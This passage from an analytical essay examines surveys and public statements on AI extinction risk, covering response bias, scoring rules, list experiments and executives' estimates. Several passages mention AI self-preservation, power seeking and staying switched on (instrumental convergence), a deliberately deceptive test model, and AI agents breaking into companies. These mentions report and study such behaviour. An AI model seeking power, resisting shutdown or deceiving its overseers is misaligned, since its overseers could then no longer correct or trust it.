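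Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of superhuman machines. Most persuasively, respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median of 5% as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have responded in order to raise the alarm.

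That still leaves people like Dietterich, who stay away because they find the subject misguided. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. If all of them had answered zero, the share putting at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. Nobody can do the same calculation for the four-fifths of invited researchers who never opened the survey. AI Impacts notes that 15% is a respectable response rate for a survey this size, and that a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London had a response rate of only 4%. But a low response rate can bias the result even if it is typical of such surveys.

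The known differences between respondents and non-respondents could bias the results in either direction. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had done their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was higher. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her, and she suspected that busy senior people are less likely to answer.

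Critics object that AI Impacts has taken money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which also support work on extinction risk from AI. Grace replies that such surveys are easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. It would be odd to spend about $100,000 on making a sample more representative and then rig the questions. But funders can still influence which surveys exist. Researchers with different backers might have asked four questions about surveillance or lost jobs and one about extinction, and journalists would have written different headlines.

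A strongly self-selected audience answered quite differently from the respondents in these surveys. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, moderated and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk. Its question about extinction or disempowerment was almost the same as the general one from AI Impacts. The median answer was between 40% and 60% before the talk and between 60% and 80% afterwards.

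Some of the difference from the researchers' 5% comes from the question. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and had them choose from seven ranges, with 40–60% in the middle, instead of giving their own number. But they also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same wording as two earlier surveys. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since then, but it is unlikely to have risen from 40% to 93%. The simplest explanation is that people who attend a talk about human extinction already take the idea seriously.

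The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Some newcomers may have felt awkward about rejecting an argument they had just heard, even on an anonymous form. They had also heard the case mainly from one committed speaker, who later co-wrote the study.

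### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines why one researcher answers 1% and another 40%. It put nine statements about AI to 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, whose answers tended to fall into two groups. Some saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, thought that humans could always switch it off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Others expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with drives towards self-preservation and control that nobody had deliberately given it.

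This disagreement would account for much of the spread in the AI Impacts results. Anyone who regards AI as a tool will think people would have to cause extinction on purpose, and will probably give a very low number. In the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait for which the median answer was less than an even chance. The best-known argument for extinction depends on AI systems seeking power, and many researchers are apparently unconvinced that they will.

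Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about AI safety research. An important idea in that research is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. In the detailed results, 63% of respondents had either never heard of it or heard only the name. (Field's abstract puts the share who had heard of it at 21%, but the detailed results imply at least 37%.) He concludes that people communicating about AI safety should begin by explaining its concepts.

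However, ignorance may not explain why the others are calm. People who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and pick up the vocabulary, so the worry could have come before the knowledge. The sample is also small and partly hand-picked. Only one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and the roughly ten safety researchers came mostly from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that he had joined.

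The survey shows why a single question about worry can mislead. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Either figure alone would give a misleading picture of what experts believe about AI.

### Smaller disasters

Researchers also worry about harms short of extinction. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 73% thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind, and Grace suspects the part for extinction alone is low.

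Experts give much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see how their peers reasoned, and revise their answers over several rounds. For 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered, the 272 participants put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it could also mean severe damage to democracy or privacy.

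Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting competitions) how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

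The two groups' order was reversed for extinction. IDM reports that in an earlier tournament run by the Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century was near 3% among AI experts and well below 1% among superforecasters. Superforecasters evidently think AI can do harm. A likely reason for the reversal is that they rely heavily on how often similar things have happened. Industrial accidents that kill 50 people are common, but no technology has ever wiped out humanity.

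Neither group is clearly more credible. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting unprecedented events decades ahead. AI researchers know the technology better, but Grace and colleagues point out that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own subject. Both groups expect AI to do serious damage by 2050, so the disagreement can't be explained by one group failing to take AI seriously.

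### Percentages and odds

All these surveys rely on people being able to express a very small chance accurately. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 on college graduates. They showed some participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them for the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, these answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given without such help. A full six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one chance in 20 million.

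One explanation is that people asked for a percentage think only of whole numbers from 0 to 100. Someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely but not impossible may write 1% as a loose way of saying so, even though 1% is 3,000 times the lightning figure. The odds format lets people express tiny chances, and the examples help them see how small a chance can be. But the examples may also have lowered the answers. Everyone who used the new format saw a list of rare events, which could suggest that extinction is similarly rare. The estimates could have been much higher if Karger's team had used divorce or business failure as examples. The experiment changed the scale and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects.

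Grace gives several reasons to think that the researchers' 5% is not a tiny probability rounded up. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number will write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant something minuscule. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the others, although they had presumably come across other rare dangers. The experiment's subjects were not AI researchers, and to her knowledge nobody has repeated it.

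These arguments are a better defense of the median than of the low answers. A 1% answer from a researcher, executive or voter could be anything from a considered estimate to a polite way of saying no. The Harvard survey could not have distinguished between these, because its lowest range ran from zero to 5%.

### Paying for honest forecasts

AI Impacts paid each respondent $50, whatever they answered. Economists usually prefer to pay for accuracy, so that careless or insincere answers earn less. This works well for ordinary events. A common method is the Brier score, which is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one.

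Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%. If she says 30%, her score will be 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry, so on average she expects 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 10% to please the organiser of an outdoor wedding, she expects 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse. Saying 50% would also give 0.25. In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². She can't change the first part, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

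Suppose the event is human extinction by 2050, the prize is $100 × (1 − the Brier score), and our forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 10%. If everyone dies, she can't collect or spend the prize, so her report only affects her winnings if humanity survives. In that case *x* is 0 and she receives $100 × (1 − *p*²), which is $99 if she reports her true belief and $100 if she reports zero. Reporting zero would still get her $100 if she believed extinction was 90% likely, so the prize rewards her for denying the risk however worried she is. Paying her in advance creates the same problems as bets on the end of the world, in which the loser has to pay the money back later.

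The formula also barely penalizes people for confusing very small probabilities, even when they survive to collect. A forecaster who believes the chance is one in a million but writes 1% loses about a cent of her expected $100. Paying for accuracy therefore couldn't easily show whether the college graduates believed their percentages or their odds.

Forecasting teams can avoid the problem of collecting payment after extinction by asking about a disaster that leaves survivors. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article describes a question from the Forecasting Research Institute about AI causing the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. Most people could still be alive to check the answer, but a forecaster might reasonably worry about dying in the disaster or not being paid after 800 million deaths.

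In 2021, Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for forecasts of extinction itself. The organisers divide forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pay each person according to how accurately they predict the other group's median forecast. They can settle the payments within weeks, without waiting to see whether extinction happens. They hope each group will expect the other to look for the truth, since that is the most obvious answer for careful people to agree on without communicating. If so, a forecaster's best guess about the other group's answer is her own honest estimate.

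But reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, and people can agree on a number for bad reasons. Once newspapers have reported a 5% chance of extinction, both groups could answer 5% without thinking and collect nearly the full prize. The method can also discourage people from revealing good private evidence of danger. Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes the risk is 30% because of something he has seen at work, but expects the other group's median to be 3%. Under the Brier formula, with that median in place of *x*, he expects to lose $7.29 of his $100 if he says 30% and nothing if he says 3%.

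## Surveys and interviews of chief executives, investors and laboratory staff

Survey teams can find AI researchers through their published papers and write to thousands of them at once. Chief executives are fewer and busier, and an assistant usually reads their mail first, so pollsters tend to question them at business conferences and in membership clubs. The most quoted figure on executives' views on AI extinction risk came from one of these gatherings.

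### The Yale poll of June 2023

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale University, runs an institute that regularly brings chief executives together. At its online summit about AI on 12 June 2023, 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, answered a poll, according to Egan's CNN report, *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. In the poll, 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% said it could do so in five. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

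CNN described the 42% as believing that AI "has the potential to destroy humanity". Like "could potentially" in Quinnipiac's question to the public, this wording is only about possibility. A chief executive could have chosen the ten-year answer whether they put the chance of destruction at 0.01%, 5% or 60%. The poll therefore can't show whether executives were more or less worried than AI researchers.

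The answer options, as CNN reported them, had no place for someone who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years. The last option also combined a belief (it could never happen) with a feeling (not worried). An executive who thought this outcome possible but very unlikely had to either sound alarmed or deny that it could happen.

In a separate question, 42% of the executives said the potential catastrophe from AI was overstated, and 58% said it was not. The 42% who called it overstated need not have been the same people as the 42% who saw a danger, though Al-Sibai, in *42 Percent of CEOs Think AI May Destroy Humanity This Decade*, found the matching percentages ironic. Most of those who called the danger overstated probably came from the 58% who said AI would never destroy humanity. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% said both that AI would never destroy humanity and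 that the catastrophe was not overstated, and they may have had smaller disasters in mind.

Only 13% of the executives thought the opportunity from AI was overstated, so at least 29% believed both that AI could destroy humanity and that the opportunity was real. An executive's investment in AI is therefore poor evidence that they see no danger in it.

Journalists made the result sound stronger, as they did with polls of the public. Al-Sibai's headline placed humanity's destruction in "this decade", but the ten-year window ran to 2033, and only 8% chose the shorter window. In *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future*, the trade magazine Chief Executive changed "has the potential" to an expectation that AI might destroy humanity. It also reported that 42% thought AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% did not, the reverse of CNN's account of the second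 question. CNN's version is more likely to be right because Sonnenfeld had given it the results exclusively.

*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) notes that the summit was invitation-only, so its guests were not a random sample. More than 250 people from business, media, government, academia and entertainment attended. Executives who accept an invitation to discuss AI may think about its dangers more than others do, or may be keener to sell it. The poll also came two weeks after Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and many others had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, so the idea was in the news.

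Even a random sample of 119 would be imprecise. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people. With *p* at 0.42 and *n* at 119, the margin is about nine percentage points, so the true share could easily be from 33% to 51%. The 8% who said five years were only nine or ten people.

### Later questions at Yale

Sonnenfeld's institute has continued to poll executives, but its published results since then seldom concern extinction. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) describes a summit a year later at which executives talked about robots that fry tortilla chips and software that shortens checkout queues. At the institute's September 2025 meeting in Washington, 73% of those polled said American capitalism could compete with China in the AI race. This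 was the only published poll question about the race.

Dozens of executives met in Washington in September 2026, the same week that President Trump called the extinction risk a hoax. In a quick poll, 93% of those who answered said he was wrong to dismiss the catastrophic danger of AI, according to jabarpos.id's *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, an Indonesian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. 88% said Trump should raise cooperation on AI safety with China, but about three-quarters expected that he wouldn't press for shared limits. The result surprised even Sonnenfeld. Many of the guests ran companies far from Silicon Valley, such as the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning.

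The two polls asked questions too different to show that alarm among executives had risen from 42% to 93%. An executive who saw only a 1% chance of catastrophe could still reject the word "hoax". The question also named President Trump, with whom many of these executives had other quarrels. At the 2025 meeting, 71% had said his tariffs hurt their business. Some of the 93% may have been expressing a general view of his judgement.

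The later poll still counts against the idea that only AI companies and people close to them take the danger seriously. Very few of the executives polled thought catastrophic risk from AI was made up, although many of them had no laboratory or safety research to promote.

### AI as a business risk

Larger surveys of executives regularly find AI near the top of their worries. The Conference Board, an American business research group, and the Business Council, an association of chief executives, survey the heads of large companies every quarter. In early February 2026, 60% of 142 chief executives named AI or new technology as a top concern, and for the first time no other concern ranked higher, according to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026). In July the share was 58% of 136, behind cyber threats at 63%, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Confidence Increased in Q3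 2026* (2026).

These figures measure concern about business. The July question was about risks to the executive's own industry. Axios attributed the February result to a nervous stock market, where a viral post about AI or an announcement from a trucking firm that used to sell karaoke machines could lower share prices.

The Conference Board's annual survey, conducted anonymously between October and November 2025, drew responses from 1,732 executives, including 771 chief executives. *CEOs Start 2026 on Edge, Citing Uncertainty as Top Threat* reports that about 30% of the chief executives, and 38% of those in the United States, expected AI to affect their companies badly in 2026. Only 17% said the same of climate events. The Conference Board's *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026* attributes the concern about AI to companies adopting it faster than they can govern it, train their staff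 for it or make money from it. In the same survey, AI and other technology were the chief executives' top investment priority.

The Conference Board's figure could rise while fear of extinction fell. A newspaper's chief executive who was certain that AI would ruin her company next year would raise the figure, even if she thought extinction impossible. A soft-drinks executive who put extinction by 2045 at 20% but saw no threat to next year's sales would not raise it.

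The autumn survey ran from 21 September to 5 October 2026, just after the warnings from Anthropic staff. *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (Peck, 2026) reports that concern about AI had risen significantly in three months, and that 94% of the 131 chief executives put cybersecurity among their top AI-related concerns. That is a natural response after AI agents had broken into real companies that summer. An executive who also feared extinction could still list cybersecurity because his own staff can do something about it, so the result doesn't show that executives had considered extinction and dismissed it. Most of these companies also kept their spending plans.

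In a 2026 survey of 1,400 chief executives by the consulting firm KPMG, 31% named cybersecurity as the greatest threat to business growth, according to People Matters' *31% flag cyber risks, 28% cite economic uncertainty*. When KPMG asked about obstacles to using AI, 57% chose ethical concerns, but this meant issues such as privacy, bias and transparency.

Two surveys of investors also reported no estimate of extinction risk. Bank of America asks fund managers every month to name the biggest "tail risk", meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. In November 2025, 45% chose an AI bubble, the most common answer. They feared that AI shares would collapse because the technology would earn too little, which is almost the opposite of fearing that it will become too powerful. For its 2025 report, the Swiss bank UBS surveyed 317 family offices, firms that each manage the fortune of a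 single wealthy family. Their leading concern for the year was a global trade war.

An investor also has a professional reason to leave extinction out of such an answer. Fund managers are paid to outperform other funds, and no choice of shares would help them do that if everyone died. A manager who privately put the risk of extinction at 15% could honestly tell Bank of America that an AI bubble was the main danger to her portfolio.

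### People inside the field

Two older surveys asked people in AI organisations for probabilities. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 (38%) replied. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. For a loss of this kind caused by too little technical research on safety, the median was 20%.

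Bensinger's question covered much more than extinction. A future in which ten billion people lived comfortably under AI systems that never let them decide anything important could count as drastically less valuable. The 73 people who did not reply outnumbered those who did, so their answers could have moved the median far in either direction. He also surveyed only people who had already chosen to work on the risk.

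In 2023 Conjecture, a London company founded to work on AI alignment, surveyed its own staff and received 23 responses. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 70% from a failure to control AI and 80% from AI in general. The wording followed AI Impacts, whose 2023 survey of researchers produced medians of 10% and 5%, respectively, on very similar questions. Conjecture's staff consistently put the broader risk above the narrower one, probably because the same people answered both questions and could compare them.

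The gap between 5% and 80% shows how much the choice of workplace matters. Conjecture's founders had publicly warned about extinction, and people who found the warning absurd were unlikely to apply for a job there. Staff also talk to each other every day, so 23 answers from one office provide less independent evidence than 23 from strangers. The result fairly describes opinion at Conjecture in 2023, but it doesn't show what the thousands of people at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic believe, and it predates nearly all the models those companies now sell.

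Newer evidence mostly concerns the wider field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This preference is weak evidence of how likely a person thinks extinction is, since someone may want to slow down because of lost jobs or cyberattacks. All three Anthropic colleagues who publicly backed Jacob Coxon work on safety. A survey of laboratory staff who do not work on safety would settle the dispute over his claim.

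Laboratory staff sometimes answer outside researchers' questions. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, invited 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society to judge proposed safety practices. Of these, 51 replied, a much higher response rate than AI Impacts gets. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and employees can more easily say that companies should test their models than that their employer might cause human extinction.

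### Getting past the assistant

Researchers who study powerful people call the assistants, press officers and lawyers around them gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may refuse on the person's behalf, ask for the questions in advance or pass the questionnaire to a junior colleague. Researchers usually get past gatekeepers through an introduction from someone the person trusts. Sonnenfeld can get dozens of chief executives into a room because many of them know him. But people introduce researchers to their friends, and friends tend to share opinions, so twenty interviews arranged this way may all come from one part of an industry.

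Once they have access, researchers often prefer a semi-structured interview to a questionnaire. The interviewer covers the same topics each time but can change the order and ask follow-up questions. Follow-up questions are especially useful for extinction risk. When someone answers "10%", the interviewer can ask whether that means the death of every human, by what date, and whether the person has ever worked the number out. Interviewers who promise confidentiality can use the answers without naming the person who gave them.

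Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022, most of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked what they expected from AI, then presented the main arguments that people could lose control of advanced systems and listened to their objections. The transcripts, some of which Gates published without names, include the reasons for opinions that a survey would record only as numbers.

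Interviews can also change the opinions they are meant to record. When Gates contacted the researchers some months later, about half of those who replied said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. To stay neutral, an interviewer would have to ask for a probability estimate before presenting any argument. Even then, an executive may give a thoughtful answer to a question they first considered that morning, and the answer will look like a settled view in the transcript.

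Academics have also surveyed the very rich. In 2011 Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright arranged interviews with 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was about $7.5 million. Professional interviewers worked hard to get appointments, and 37% of the people they approached took part. The study was about politics and economic policy, but it showed that such people will spend most of an hour on a university survey. The margin of error for 83 people is about 11 percentage points, and few of them were anywhere near as rich as a technology billionaire.

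In 2017, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies. Founders tended to support higher taxes on the rich and oppose regulation of business, a combination that was unusual in either American party. Nobody could have inferred this from the remarks of a few famous founders. The same may be true of founders' views on AI extinction risk, which outsiders infer mainly from a handful of well-known men.

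### Anonymous answers

There is good evidence that executives hold back when others can identify them. *Behind closed doors, our top CEOs say Trump is bad for business* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) says that direct quotations from the Yale meeting in September 2025 were off the record under Chatham House rules. Even so, executives who had to speak about Trump's policies in front of the others were guarded, and many praised him, according to Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies*. In the anonymous poll, however, 74% said the courts were right to find his tariffs illegal. Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) attributes executives' public silence to fear of retaliation.

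Executives apparently spoke more frankly when their answers were hidden from everyone in the room than when they were only promised that they would not be quoted. This makes Coxon's claim that leaders are franker in private more plausible. But the tariff case is easier to interpret, because everyone knew whom the executives feared. With AI, people could feel pressure to hide either high or low estimates of the risk. The head of a bank might fear looking foolish if he admitted to worrying about extinction, while an engineer at a company like Conjecture might keep quiet about an estimate of 1%.

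Anonymity also protects people less when a group is small or nearly unanimous. After the September 2026 poll, a White House official who knew that a particular executive had answered could be 93% sure that he had contradicted the president. A table of answers by job title would not protect the chief executives of leading AI companies if it gave them their own row, since everyone could name them.

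The list experiment hides even more of each respondent's answer. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot this week" and "My company will hire more people next year". The second sees the same four and a sensitive one, for example "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2050". Everyone reports only how many of the statements they accept, not which ones. If the first group accepts 2.1 statements on average and the second accepts 2.5, the difference of 0.4 must come from the extra statement, so about 40% of the second group accept it.

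The method loses precision because the answers to the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. With two groups of 100 people and a standard deviation of one statement in each, the standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. (Four independent statements, each accepted by half the people, would give exactly that standard deviation.) The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 28 percentage points, so the estimate of 40% would have a confidence interval of 12% to 68%.

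| Total respondents | Margin for a direct question | Margin for a list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 131, as in the autumn Conference Board survey | 9 points | 34 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 28 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 18 points |
| 3,000 | 2 points | 7 points |

A list experiment would have a margin of error of roughly 18 points even if the heads of all the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, took part. A direct question would then have no sampling error because it would reach every executive, but a list experiment also depends on how chance divides the executives into groups.

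With 200 executives, a list experiment would be more accurate than a direct question only if lying shifted the direct answer by more than about 14 points. Researchers can reduce that margin somewhat by choosing the statements carefully, for instance by including two that few people would both accept. Anyone who accepts all five statements would reveal the sensitive answer by reporting five, and may report four instead. These drawbacks are tolerable in surveys of the public, which have thousands of respondents, but an anonymous direct question is usually better for small elites.

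### A survey that would fill the gap

A research team that wanted to know what elites believe about extinction could begin with complete lists of the heads of Fortune 500 companies, the people who run the largest investment firms and family offices, and the technical staff of the leading AI companies. These groups are small enough for the team to invite everyone in them. The team could also invite a comparison group of AI researchers and a random sample of the public.

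Chief executives, investors and laboratory staff would all answer the same questions. They would give the probability that AI kills every human by the end of 2050, and separate probabilities for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity and for a permanent loss of human control. Half of each group, chosen at random, would answer in percentages and the other half in odds, to show how much the scale affects their answers. Finally, they would say how much they had thought about the matter before.

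The team would have to spend most of its money on getting replies. If 200 of the 500 company heads answered and 20% of them put the risk of extinction above 10%, the true share among all 500 could be anywhere from 8% to 68%, depending on the views of the 300 who did not answer. Sampling-error formulas do not account for this uncertainty. If those who refused the full survey received a single-question version from someone they know, their answers would help show whether they differed from those who completed the full one.

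A university with no money from AI companies or safety charities should run the survey, and laboratory staff should answer it away from their employers' computers. Respondents could return the form without a name and send a separate card confirming this, so that the team could stop reminding them without knowing their answers. Publishing the laboratory results by broad level of seniority and by whether the person works on safety would be enough to test both Coxon's account and his colleague Samuel Marks's claim that senior people worry more.

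The same form could ask whether the respondent owns a shelter, remote land or a second citizenship, when they acquired it and which disasters they had in mind. Outsiders rarely know both a person's estimate of AI risk and what that person has bought, so they have to guess how the two are related. The survey could measure how much estimates differ between owners and non-owners of similar wealth. If they did not differ, owning a shelter would not indicate anything about its owner's estimate.

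## What executives and staff say in public, in company filings and under oath

Nobody has run such a survey, so outsiders have to rely on what executives and staff say elsewhere. Some of these statements are much better evidence than others because the speaker faces a greater penalty for a false one. A chief executive who exaggerates on a podcast risks almost nothing, but shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, and a witness who lies in court can go to prison.

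### Who has given a number

Most estimates come from interviews. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has collected company leaders' remarks about extreme risks since 2014. The table adds others from podcasts, essays and social media.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome, as the speaker put it | Time limit | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation | None | *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a podcast |
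| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Interview with Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI and SpaceX | October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None | Investment summit in Saudi Arabia |
| Elon Musk | February 2025 | 20% | "Annihilation" | None | Joe Rogan's podcast |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Post on X |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Declined to give one | A risk that is "non-zero" | None | Lex Fridman's podcast |
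| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | No number | Living through the arrival of superintelligence will feel "impressive but manageable" | None | Blog post |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | April 2024 | No number | Deception by AI is one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" | None | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | June 2023 | No number | The idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a "category error" | None | Essay |
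| Jeff Bezos, Amazon founder and investor | December 2023 | No number | AI is much more likely to save people than to destroy them | None | Lex Fridman's podcast |

Hubinger's estimate is the only one here that covers the death of every human and has a deadline. Amodei's estimate on the 2023 podcast was for a catastrophe for civilisation, including one caused by people misusing AI, and his later 25% was no more specific. Journalists often treat his numbers as if they also covered the death of every human by a deadline. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports them as a 10% to 25% chance that AI "destroys humanity". Amodei's probability of extinction is presumably lower than 25%, but he hasn't said how much lower.

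Musk's two answers are hard to reconcile if he meant them literally. He put the chance of AI going bad in any way at 10% to 20%, and four months later put the chance of annihilation alone at 20%. He was probably using both phrases for the same vague disaster, though he may have become more pessimistic. In September 2023 he had told senators only that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who now invests in AI, has used "existential risk" to mean a great many people being harmed or killed, which most people could survive.

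Hassabis told Fridman that he had no number because one would imply a precision that nobody has. That is a fair objection, and it doesn't mean he thinks the risk is small. The others without numbers have described the risk in words, which are more open to interpretation. Andreessen's phrase "category error" suggests he thinks the probability that AI will turn on people of its own accord is near zero, but in the same essay he accepted that criminals and hostile governments will use AI to do harm. Zuckerberg has said that he worries more about an untrustworthy government or company controlling a very strong AI, and that concern about bioweapons makes sense.

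### Signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did several of their senior colleagues and two co-founders of xAI. The Future of Life Institute lists no signatory from Meta's leadership.

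An executive could have signed this statement in good faith whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. A 1% chance of killing all of the world's roughly eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about the death toll of the Second World War, which is enough to justify making the risk a priority. The signatures therefore show only that these executives were willing to call the risk serious in public. Signing was also easy, because their main competitors were signing the same statement and it committed no one to any action.

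In October 2025, Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, signed a more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company head who asks for a ban on his industry's most ambitious product has more to lose than one who agrees that extinction would be bad. Still, Zhang may have expected that no ban would follow, or hoped that one would hold back his richer American competitors.

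In his essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for less than a ban. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). He must think the risk is substantial, but he gives no number in the passage. He also did not promise to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others did, but would accept the rest of the plan only if the whole industry joined in.

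### Hubinger's post

An employee who speaks against their employer's interest is usually more believable than a chief executive giving an interview. Hubinger endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning when Anthropic was weeks away from publishing its prospectus. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that he gave his own estimate and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that current models carry little risk and that he feared later systems able to improve themselves.

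His candour may have put his own money at risk. Most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee who scared investors away in September would have reduced the value of shares he couldn't yet sell. Hubinger's holdings are not public, so the amount he stood to lose is unknown.

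The risk to his career was probably smaller than it would have been at Meta, because his chief executive had been giving alarming numbers for years and Anthropic had hired him to look for this kind of danger. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described him in July 2023 planning a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to test whether standard training would remove the deception. Anthropic responded mildly in public to the September warnings, with a spokesperson citing "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and pointing to the company's safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

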